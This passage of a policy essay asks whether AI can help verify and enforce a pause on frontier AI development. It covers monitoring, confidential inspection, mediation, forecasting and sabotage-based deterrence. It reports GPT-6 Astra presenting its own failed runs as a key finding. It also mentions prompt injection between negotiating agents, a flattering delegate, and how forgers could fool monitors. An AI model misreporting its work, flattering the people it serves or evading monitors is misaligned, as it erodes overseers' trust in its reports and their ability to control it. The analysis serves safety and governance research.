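The ban matters because better algorithms would steadily undermine the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to keep the same capability out of reach. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years of progress at once, and another breakthrough could do the same.

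### How quickly a cheat could catch up

The same trend determines how long a pause can last if someone is secretly breaking it. If the violator has a fraction *f* of the paused leader's training compute, and better methods make each unit of compute *g* times as effective every year, the violator catches up after ln(1/*f*)/ln(*g*) years. The eight-month halving that Carlsmith uses corresponds to a *g* of about 2.8.

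In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a faster rate of gains from better algorithms, with a central estimate of sixfold each year. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single capability scale, then compared models that developers had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. This showed how much capability came from compute alone, and they attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms.

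| Yearly gain from better methods | Time to catch up with 10% of the compute | Time to catch up with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (Carlsmith's figure) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6 times (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 31 months |
| 50 times (top of their range) | 7 months | 14 months |

The sixfold figure is uncertain, and the range runs from no gain, in which case the cheat never catches up, to a fiftyfold gain. The estimate depends on only three families of Meta's Llama models. The gain appears to be four or five times for two of the families and about 20 times for the third. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

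Like Carlsmith's figures, all these times assume that progress continues at the same speed during the pause. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model that helps show what might happen if progress slows. In it, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If a pause cut research compute by 90% and left labour unchanged, progress would fall to about 35% of its earlier speed. The cheat with 10% of the leader's compute would then need about 43 months at the sixfold rate, instead of 15.

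AI could reverse this effect. In the same model, ten times as much research labour would slightly more than make up for losing 90% of the research compute. A cheat might get that labour from AI agents, though running them would use some of its scarce chips. This is a good reason to start a pause before AI can do most of the research. Scher and colleagues would start one before then, partly because a later agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

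Cheats with few chips may also benefit less from new methods than the table assumes. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, the same method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. This would slow a very small project much more than it would slow a government with thousands of hidden chips.

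### What Anthropic's disclosure means for compute limits

In December 2026 Kaplan released unusually direct evidence about the relative importance of compute and algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient guide to a model's capability.

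A limit at 10²⁶ FLOPs would therefore miss many of the models it was meant to catch. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in the article, also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He still regards compute as an important foundation of AI development.

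The disclosure is less damaging to MIRI's draft agreement, whose ceiling of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, but it makes hidden projects look more dangerous. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on compute, citing Plan A, which would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. One commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumed. Another replied that Kaplan was describing most models, perhaps not the strongest, and that the important figure is the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. That figure is not public, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how low a safe limit would have to be.

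Regulators could lower the compute limit as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a panel of experts that would run broad tests of capability and lower the limit when a model matched an earlier one with less compute. This is practical for models that regulators can test, but a secret improvement could leave the limit too high without the panel knowing.

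Limits on pretraining alone would leave another gap, because reinforcement learning can make a model more capable after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. Inspectors would have to examine this later training too, and AI Frontiers proposes that they measure how much each model improves and check which skills the training data targets.

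### The work left for AI

Premise 1 looks false for a pause of a year or two between governments willing to admit each other's inspectors. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that would initially depend on inspectors with physical access to chips, and they thought it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then. The calculation is less favorable in late 2026, but a cheat with 1% of the leader's compute would still need about two and a half years to catch up at the sixfold rate. The premise is more plausible if the pause is longer or if governments refuse to open their laboratories.

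If they do refuse, AI that reads inspection data without revealing it could be valuable. The secure processors in the table might check how a chip is being used, and one version might be ready to install in less than two years. But these processors cannot easily distinguish research meant to make AI safer from research meant to make it more capable, and people find this hard too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect definition. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let dangerous work through. Human inspectors could apply a broad rule of this kind, but it would stop some useful safety research.

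AI could also help inspectors search a large company's messages, code and logs, which are far more than a team of people can read. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might have AI agents flag possible violations for people to review. That would make whole-lab inspection more thorough, but inspectors could begin without AI by sampling records and concentrating on the jobs that use the most compute.

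AI would probably help least with detecting secret research on algorithms. An AI inspector can read only the records that someone gives it or that an intelligence agency obtains, and a small team can keep its work on computers that neither the inspector nor the agency can reach. AI might still find clues in purchases, travel or intercepted messages, but governments would need much wider surveillance to collect that data. Reducing the number of unmonitored chips may work better, because the team would have less compute for testing its ideas.

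## What each restraint task demands of an AI system

Premise 2 holds that any AI able to support restraint is at or near the frontier. Whether this is true depends on the job, and the jobs proposed for AI vary widely. A system can fall short at any of them in three ways. It may lack the capability to do the work well, even when nobody interferes. It may be unreliable, making errors too often or whenever someone tries to fool it. Or it may be insecure, so that secrets leak or outsiders tamper with it. A lack of capability supports the premise most strongly, because the usual remedy is a more powerful model. More powerful models also tend to make fewer mistakes, but careful testing and second checks improve reliability too. Security often depends on chips, locks and software that engineers can improve without changing the model.

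### Monitoring

A monitoring system searches large amounts of data for the few items that deserve a person's attention. For a restraint agreement, the data would include logs of data centre jobs, satellite images, and chip trade records. Forethought sketches such a system for overseeing public institutions. An institution deposits its records in a secure store, and software indexes them alongside its public claims. The AI then looks for contradictions and departures from normal procedure, investigates the suspicious ones, and alerts people only to serious, well-supported cases. A monitoring system for a restraint agreement could check declared training runs and chip sales in the same way.

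This work requires careful reading, some knowledge of how developers train AI, and the ability to tell when two records describe the same thing under different names. It requires little originality or long-range planning. Forethought thinks that present systems can already do the core of it fairly reliably. They are also getting better at analysing sites. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, and such images do not show what a building's chips are computing.

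A fairly modest model can be very useful for finding violations in job records if people review the results. Suppose that a million records contain ten violations, and that the AI catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the innocent records. Inspectors would then review about 10,000 records, including the nine violations. More than 99.9% of the flags would be false, so they would be useless as verdicts, but the inspectors would have 99% less to read. A second check with the same error rates, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, would leave about 100 false alarms and eight of the ten violations.

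Forethought warns that wrongly reporting an institution for dishonesty could do significant harm, and suggests letting the accused submit more data in reply. It also doubts that current systems are reliable enough to keep false alarms rare across very large collections of records.

Deliberate deception is the greater difficulty. Forethought considers the technical requirements substantially higher when an institution manipulates the data it deposits, perhaps using its own AI. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably struggle to tell what a state's chips are doing from their power use alone, though temporary access to the code would help by letting them record the power use of known jobs. If forgers can use the best AI available, an old monitor may gradually lose its ability to detect forgeries.

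However, forging a log is harder than catching the forgery, because a false log has to agree with the power meter, the chip count, the purchase records and what staff tell interviewers, while the monitor needs to find only one contradiction. Premise 2 is therefore mostly false for monitoring. It becomes more plausible only if the suspected party controls all the data the monitor has.

Developers could test how well such tools work before any agreement exists. Forethought proposes using the internal documents of well-understood scandals, such as the emails of the energy company Enron. A model may already know the answers about Enron from its training, so a fair test would also need cases it has never encountered.

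### Confidential inspection

Confidential inspection uses many of the same skills, but the inspecting side never sees the evidence. In Forethought's sketch, the AI auditor starts with hypotheses, such as that a company ran no undeclared training, and records how far each document supports or undermines each one. More ambitious versions would let the parties trust the auditor's hardware without trusting whoever runs it, and might one day use robots to visit offices and interview staff.

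Forethought describes six coordination technologies, ordered roughly by how achievable they are today, and puts this one last because it must be very reliable. The other five are faster group discussion, automated negotiation, cheap arbitration, matchmaking between people with shared interests, and public oversight. When a monitoring system raises a false alarm, a person can look at the record and dismiss it. Here the other government can rely only on the auditor's report, and the inspected party controls everything the auditor reads. That party could present a convincing copy of the company with the incriminating files removed, so Forethought suggests that the first prototype be a system that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real or counterfeit. Both governments would also have to believe that nobody had given the auditor a hidden loyalty.

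*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, proposes a narrower design in which parties who distrust each other agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customer data safely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. The model examines the code and the database but can answer only YES or NO. In an inspection between states, the question might be whether any job in a set of logs trained a model above the agreed limit.

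The general problem, an old one in cryptography, is how several parties with private data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ can learn *y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for some agreed function *F* without learning anything else about one another's data. Cryptographers can solve this with mathematical guarantees when *F* is a precise calculation, such as finding the larger of two numbers. But nobody can write down an exact formula for detecting a training run disguised as something else. Shumailov and colleagues propose having a model judge such questions in ordinary language, and they accept that this weakens the guarantees.

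Restricting the output caps how much the answer itself can reveal. If the model must choose among *k* permitted answers, each answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A thousand YES or NO answers therefore carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. At up to 17 bits for each token (a word or part of a word), a written report of 1,000 tokens could carry about two kilobytes, enough to explain an important research idea. Forethought's auditor writes a report, so it could tell the parties more than a YES or NO would, but it could also leak more secret information.

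Even short answers can reveal too much if one side chooses the questions freely. Twenty well-chosen YES or NO questions can locate a secret number to within about one part in a million, so the parties would have to agree on the questions in advance.

Shumailov and colleagues require the model to be capable and trustworthy, to keep no memory of what it reads, and to run in a system that controls exactly what information goes in and out. Their example is an imaginary machine with an openly published model built into its hardware. The parties check the machine against its blueprints with X-rays, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and erase its memory after each use. Real systems only partly meet these requirements.

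The same researchers tested whether a model could check an answer to a puzzle in which each point in a network has one of three colours and no two linked points may share a colour. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points. It judged only 35% of the colourings correctly and recognised just 14% of the valid ones. The model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also noticed that models succeeded more often when they wrote a program to do the checking. This suggests that an inspector could leave exact calculations to ordinary software and use its judgement where no formula exists.

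A working prototype followed in September 2026. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, combine four protections:

1. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that the machine's other software cannot read or alter.
2. The hardware produces a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it together with a fresh random number from the party that is checking. The signature shows that the agreed program is running, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature.
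3. Special training makes the model less likely to repeat secrets when someone tries to extract them.
4. A second model screens each answer and rewrites any that would reveal something sensitive.

Duddu and He tested this on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Without the protections, 49% to 100% of answers to hostile queries revealed marked secrets, depending on the model and the task. With them, 0 to 4% did. The models lost at most about five percentage points on tests of general knowledge. One model's score for finding what several private collections had in common fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1.

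These results count against premise 2, since models far behind the frontier kept most of the secrets. But the models were answering short questions about encyclopedia-style passages. Finding a disguised training run in a company's records would require much more understanding, and a model that keeps the records secret is still no help if it reaches the wrong verdict.

Even a low rate of remaining leaks adds up over many queries. If each hostile query has a 1% chance of drawing out a secret, independently of the others, the chance that 100 of them draw out nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each has a 4% chance, that figure falls below 2%. Duddu and He note that the true leakage may be higher, because they counted only secrets that an automatic detector had flagged. Their detector looks for things like personal details, and a valuable research idea spread over fifty messages would be much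 harder to flag.

Database size is another obstacle. The prototype searches a database by reading every record in a fixed order, because someone who sees which records a system opens can learn something about the question. Each record takes about two to three seconds, so 100,000 records take between two and four days on one graphics chip. Duddu and He consider larger collections prohibitive. An AI company has far more than 100,000 messages, files and logs, though inspectors could divide the reading among many chips.

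The hardest assumption for rival states to accept is that everyone trusts the maker of the hardware. The prototype uses Intel and Nvidia chips, and a Chinese official might reasonably suspect that the American government could access the chips' keys. Duddu and He also leave out side channels, such as timing or power use, through which a protected computer can leak information. Cryptography could remove the need to trust the chip, but a system they cite takes about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 1,000-token report would take about three and a half days to write, and reading the evidence would take far longer.

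The parties can fully check a system only if they can see its model and code, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that anyone who has the model can also experiment on it privately until they find inputs that fool it.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave AI work on secret data a medium chance of being feasible and expected it to take one to four years. Their main example is an "evaluations bot", which two countries would build together to test each other's models. To test thoroughly, the bot would have to run repeated experiments and retrain the model. This is close to an AI researcher's work, so such an inspector might be at or near threshold F, where AI can automate frontier research. An inspector that only reads logs could be much weaker. In both cases the parties would still need hardware that neither side could corrupt, which a stronger model would not provide.

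### Negotiation and mediation

AI can help people reach agreement by mediating a discussion among them or by bargaining on their behalf. Forethought considers mediation the most achievable of its six technologies. Its system would interview each participant privately, map the points of agreement and dispute, and propose a statement or a next step. The participants would then approve it or object, and the system would revise it.

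*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known early trial in Britain of a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected the one with the broadest predicted support. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it. The study had 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's in 56% of direct comparisons. Their views also moved closer together.

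The Habermas Machine used a version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so useful mediation doesn't require a frontier system. But the participants had little to gain by lying about their opinions, and no government had to give anything up.

Bargaining is harder. In Forethought's sketch, each party's AI delegate asks about any unclear wishes and plans a strategy, while a neutral mediator receives private information from both sides. The number of possible deals could be very large. Ten issues with five options each allow about 9.8 million packages. A computer can score them all quickly, but only if it is told what each government would accept, and governments may not have worked this out themselves.

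In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm agents tended to get better results, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the value. Some agents also used prompt injection, sending text designed to hijack the other side's model. A diplomat can recognise and ignore a rude or deceptive message, but a vulnerable AI delegate might obey it or reveal its government's lowest acceptable offer.

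Better models may reduce that weakness, but they cannot remove every reason to mislead the mediator. Suppose that one government would accept a pause in return for concessions worth at least 4, and the other would offer concessions worth up to 6. A mediator that proposes the midpoint would suggest 5. If the first government claims to need 5.5, the proposal rises to 5.75. If the second claims that it can offer only 5, the proposal falls to 4.5. If both make these claims, the mediator finds no deal, although both would have gained from one. Forethought notes that, according to impossibility theorems, a mediator cannot always prevent this without giving up many good deals. An AI could check some of the claims by reading each side's private papers, but then it would need the same security as a confidential inspector.

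Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist today, and that no one has solved how to make an AI delegate serve its user's real interests rather than merely please them. A flattering delegate could be particularly harmful in arms control if it assured a leader that the other side was about to give in. Forethought recommends starting with low-stakes negotiations, such as those over office temperature, and expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business.

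In talks on restraint, AI is therefore probably most practical as an adviser that helps each team understand its own priorities and suggests packages of terms for people to discuss. Current models can attempt this. Negotiators can reject bad advice, so the AI can be useful without being reliable enough to sign agreements itself.

### Forecasting

Of the restraint tasks, forecasting has the best evidence on AI ability, because contest organisers can score thousands of predictions against what happened. A forecasting bot takes a question with a deadline, searches for evidence and produces a probability. According to *FutureEval*, a series of contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, most winning bots average several forecasts, correct for past overconfidence or underconfidence, and avoid extreme probabilities.

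AI matched skilled human forecasters in 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and AI, with 661 points, 40 ahead of the best human. AI systems held five of the top ten places. They finished first and second when the contest ended in September, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that no AI had won before. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reached a similar conclusion using ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction.

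*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, when Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, the gap was 1.25 points, and by the summer it was 0.26. If the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

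Individual professionals still took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. Which bots were combined also mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so a government could not simply average whatever forecasts it could find.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes that AI forecasters have reached parity with humans. Its *Not So Fast* argues that AI forecasts rely on market prices and move whenever the market does, and that contest questions are all short-term. The first complaint is serious for restraint, because there may be no useful market for a question such as whether a secret AI project exists. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's finding that professionals led by a large margin, but results from spring and summer 2026 have superseded it.

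As for premise 2, the winning bots depend on strong models. Metaculus found that clever prompting alone cannot make up for a weaker model, but that good scaffolding, the software that lets a model search and check its work, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Forecasting at the level of the best people therefore requires a model close to today's frontier, but not a more powerful one. The human standard stays roughly where it is while the frontier advances, so a model that barely meets that standard now will be well behind the frontier in a year or two.

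The contests mostly test ordinary questions, but governments considering restraint would ask harder, conditional ones, such as how the risk of a disaster would change if two countries paused. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago and found that AI did significantly worse on them. The experts he consulted thought that AI still lagged behind the best human forecasters on these questions and expected it to improve gradually.

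Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If governments would pause only after a frightening accident, disasters might be more likely in years with a pause because the situation was already dangerous, even if pausing reduced the danger. An AI could try to isolate the effect of pausing by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and changing only the decision to pause. Alexander says that at least one company tries something similar, though no study shows how well it works. Researchers at the institute plan to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from the same position after changing one thing. Real governments are much less predictable than a game, but the experiment could show whether AI can tell causal questions from conditional ones.

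Forecasts of AI itself have been especially poor. Alexander notes that both people and machines have underestimated its progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A forecaster with this bias would advise governments to start a pause too late.

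On the questions that matter most to restraint, AI forecasters fall short partly because they aren't capable enough and partly because their accuracy is unproven. A forecasting bot can build a track record on elections within months, but nobody can score its forecasts of human extinction in time to learn from them.

### Designing verification hardware

AI might also help build the devices that make the other tasks easier. Baker and colleagues list the engineering problems that remain: designing devices that intercept the data passing between chips, writing software that compares this traffic with the declared work, making enclosures that reveal tampering, and scanning finished chips to check that their layout matches the published design, so that neither side can add a hidden circuit.

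An AI that developed verification hardware would need skill in electronics, programming and computer security. There is little direct evidence of how well current systems would do the whole job, though AI already does parts of ordinary chip design. Google, for example, has used its AlphaChip system to arrange components on several generations of its AI processors. Verification hardware is harder to design than ordinary chips because it has to withstand attacks by a government that keeps the device in its building and may have years to study it.

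The designer does not have to be trustworthy, because both governments can examine the design before relying on it and have their own engineers and AI systems attack it. In this respect the task is easier than confidential inspection, where the parties have to trust an answer they cannot check. Everyone could still miss a subtle flaw, especially if one side's AI was much better at finding flaws than the other's. That skill is also dangerous, since an AI that can find weaknesses in a sealed monitoring device can probably find them in other protected computers. Premise 2 is therefore somewhat plausible for security testing, and much less so for routine engineering.

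People could also do the work themselves. Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing and testing one kind of secure processor would take under two years, without assuming any help from AI. AI might shorten that time, but probably not in proportion to its speed. If design took 12 months of a 24-month project and AI made it four times as fast, the project would still take 15 months, because the other 12 months would go to making the devices and trying to break them. Baker and colleagues also list obstacles that better designs would not remove, such as persuading chipmakers to adopt them and building small computing centres that both sides can secure.

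### Enforcement

Enforcement starts with a ruling on whether someone has broken the agreement. Forethought sketches an AI arbitrator that confirms with the parties what their contract means, gathers evidence when a dispute arises, considers the case from several points of view and explains its decision. It could then release money the parties deposited in advance, and either side could appeal to a human. Forethought thinks present models can do basic versions of the main steps. But the models may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, and they can't handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world.

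Enforcing some penalties takes hardly any intelligence once the parties have agreed on them. For example, two governments could place chips under joint control and have simple software switch them off if either country expelled the inspectors. Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI could enforce certain treaty provisions itself. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and propose that several parties be required to approve any action. This is a sensible precaution, because a false alarm would otherwise shut down a country's computers before anyone had looked at the evidence.

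Restraining a government that has not consented to such controls requires a different approach. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can deter one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to gaining overwhelming power through AI, its rivals disable the project through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

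The bootstrapping objection is strongest here if AI is to carry out the sabotage. How capable a log-reading AI must be depends on the logs, and a forecaster has to match the best people, but an AI that attacks a leading laboratory has to beat its defenses, which may include the most capable AI in the world. This requirement rises as frontier AI improves, so an attacker even one generation behind might fail. The necessary skills are also dangerous whoever controls the AI. An AI that can disable a great power's best-protected computers has much of what it would need to disempower humanity, which puts threshold S close to D.

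But deterrence by sabotage can work without such an AI. Major powers already have intelligence agencies, cyber forces and missiles under human command. Carlsmith mentions that cooperating states could build their data centres to be vulnerable to attack if cooperation breaks down. Enforcement would then require less capability, but each country would lose some protection against its other enemies too. For enforcement by force, premise 2 is therefore largely true of AI that does the fighting, but premise 1 is weak because states have other ways to fight.

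Deterrence has serious problems. The parties may disagree about which projects are threatening enough to attack, and sabotage cannot destroy an idea or easily reach a project spread over many small sites. Deterrence also makes monitoring errors much more dangerous, because a false alarm that would only waste an inspector's afternoon could start a war if a government responded with a strike. Forethought warns that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats. AI could reduce some of these risks by giving leaders better evidence before they decide, which would require an analyst's skills but no access to weapons.

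| Task | Ability needed | Present state | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Careful reading, matching of records, knowledge of AI development | Core work feasible if people review the alerts | Reliability against forged data |
| Confidential inspection | The same, plus resistance to deception and leaks | Prototype with small models and simple questions; leaks in up to about 5% of answers under attack | Security and reliability |
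| Mediation and negotiation | Understanding preferences, finding deals, resisting manipulation | Successful mediation among volunteers; large trials of AI bargaining | Security; loyalty to the user's real interests |
| Forecasting | Research and sound judgement of probabilities | About equal to top professionals on ordinary short-term questions | Capability and proof on conditional, causal and AI-related questions |
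| Designing verification hardware | Electronics, programming and security research | AI does parts of chip design; little direct evidence on the whole task | Security testing, then manufacture and adoption |
| Enforcement by ruling or agreed penalty | Legal judgement and weighing of evidence | Basic arbitration feasible; simple penalties need little AI | Reliability and proof of neutrality |
| Enforcement by AI sabotage | Ability to defeat frontier defences | States have other means of attack | Capability, at a level that is itself dangerous |

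## Whether restraint tasks need less capability than alignment research

Some AI companies already want AI to take over much of alignment research. If helping with restraint takes less capability than that (S is below A), a restraint-support system would need no capability beyond what those companies already plan to build. Carlsmith tentatively raises this possibility as an example of how AI might become useful for different safety purposes at different levels of capability.

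How high A is depends on how much of the research the AI has to do. Carlsmith aims for what the alignment researcher Jan Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Much weaker systems already help with parts of the work, such as checking other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating and picking out transcripts in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. S covers a similar range, from sorting records to giving a verdict on a rival state, so a fair comparison has to match easy tasks with easy ones and hard tasks with hard ones.

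### Five properties of the work

| Property | Restraint work | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of ability | Often one task at a time, such as reading logs or comparing offers | Proposing ideas, criticising them, running experiments and interpreting results |
| Need for new ideas | Low for inspection, higher for designing hardware or deals | High, since nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe |
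| Ease of checking the output | Easy for an alleged violation, hard for a clean report | Easy where a score exists, hard for conceptual arguments |
| Presence of an adversary | Nearly always, perhaps a state with frontier AI of its own | Only if an AI involved in the research is scheming |
| Cost of one error | A false accusation or a missed violation could end a treaty | Usually a wasted experiment, but enormous if people wrongly conclude that an AI is safe |

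The argument for a lower S is that much of the work is routine. Matching records requires no new discoveries, and people can quickly check whatever the AI flags. Monitoring therefore reduces the amount people have to read, while AI-produced research adds to it because somebody still has to decide which results are right.

Forecasts are also easy to score, and Carlsmith notes that developers can use the scores to train an AI as well as to judge it.

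However, an inspector has an opponent who is trying to mislead it. A neural network may be hard to understand, but it isn't trying to mislead the researchers who study it unless it is scheming. S for inspection therefore rises as forgers' tools improve, while A stays roughly fixed because its standard is the top human expert. S could start below A and later pass it.

Mistakes also do more harm in inspection. Suppose an AI gives a monthly verdict on each of 20 data centres for five years, for a total of 1,200 verdicts. If it wrongly reports a violation in one of every 1,000 honest cases, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. To keep that chance below 5%, it could wrongly report a violation in only about one of every 23,000 honest cases.

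The parties can achieve most of the needed reduction in false accusations without a better model by having people review each accusation before anyone acts on it. If the reviewers catch 95% of the false ones, the chance that one gets through over the five years falls to about 6%. But the accusing side can't do this review when inspections are confidential, so S for confidential inspection could well be as high as A.

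A report of no violations is harder to check than an accusation, whoever reviews it. The report looks the same whether there were no violations or the inspector missed them.

### Epoch AI's test of real work

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same models both inspections and alignment research to do. The nearest substitute comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, because some of its work resembles verification and some resembles alignment research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also designs experiments and interprets the results, as alignment researchers do.

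In October 2026, Epoch tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch scored the work against the requirements it sets for its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%.

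The next round, in November, included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

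Work can get a high score and still not be good enough to accept. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the October work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI inspector that made the same mistake might report a broken sensor as a hidden training run.

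The results are some evidence that S is below A. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Analysing a data centre is also a real part of verification, and two models already did it at a professional level, though not quite at Epoch's level.

But one organisation's tasks can't settle the question. The eleven tasks covered five areas, with only two or three in each, and none of the areas was alignment research or treaty inspection. The models were also working for a friendly employer. Epoch's tasks were not designed to test how models handle an opponent who forges evidence, which is the main reason to think that S might be high. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in less than a month, so any gap between S and A might not last long enough for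 governments to use it.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

Claude has already done very well at one piece of alignment research, which suggests that at least some of this work needs less capability than Epoch's results imply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI smarter than they are.

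The experiment measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed:

performance gap recovered = (*p* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak teacher's score, *c* is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers, and *p* is its score after learning from the weak teacher. If *w* is 60%, *c* is 80% and *p* is 70%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between *w* and *c*, or 0.5.

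Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Anthropic then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each had its own computing environment, a vague suggestion of where to start, and a forum for sharing results with the others. The agents chose their own ideas, ran experiments, and sent their answers to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

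The contest somewhat favoured the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who describe the study in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also let the agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. For a laboratory that needs alignment research done quickly, it may not matter much whether the agents succeeded through insight or by running many experiments.

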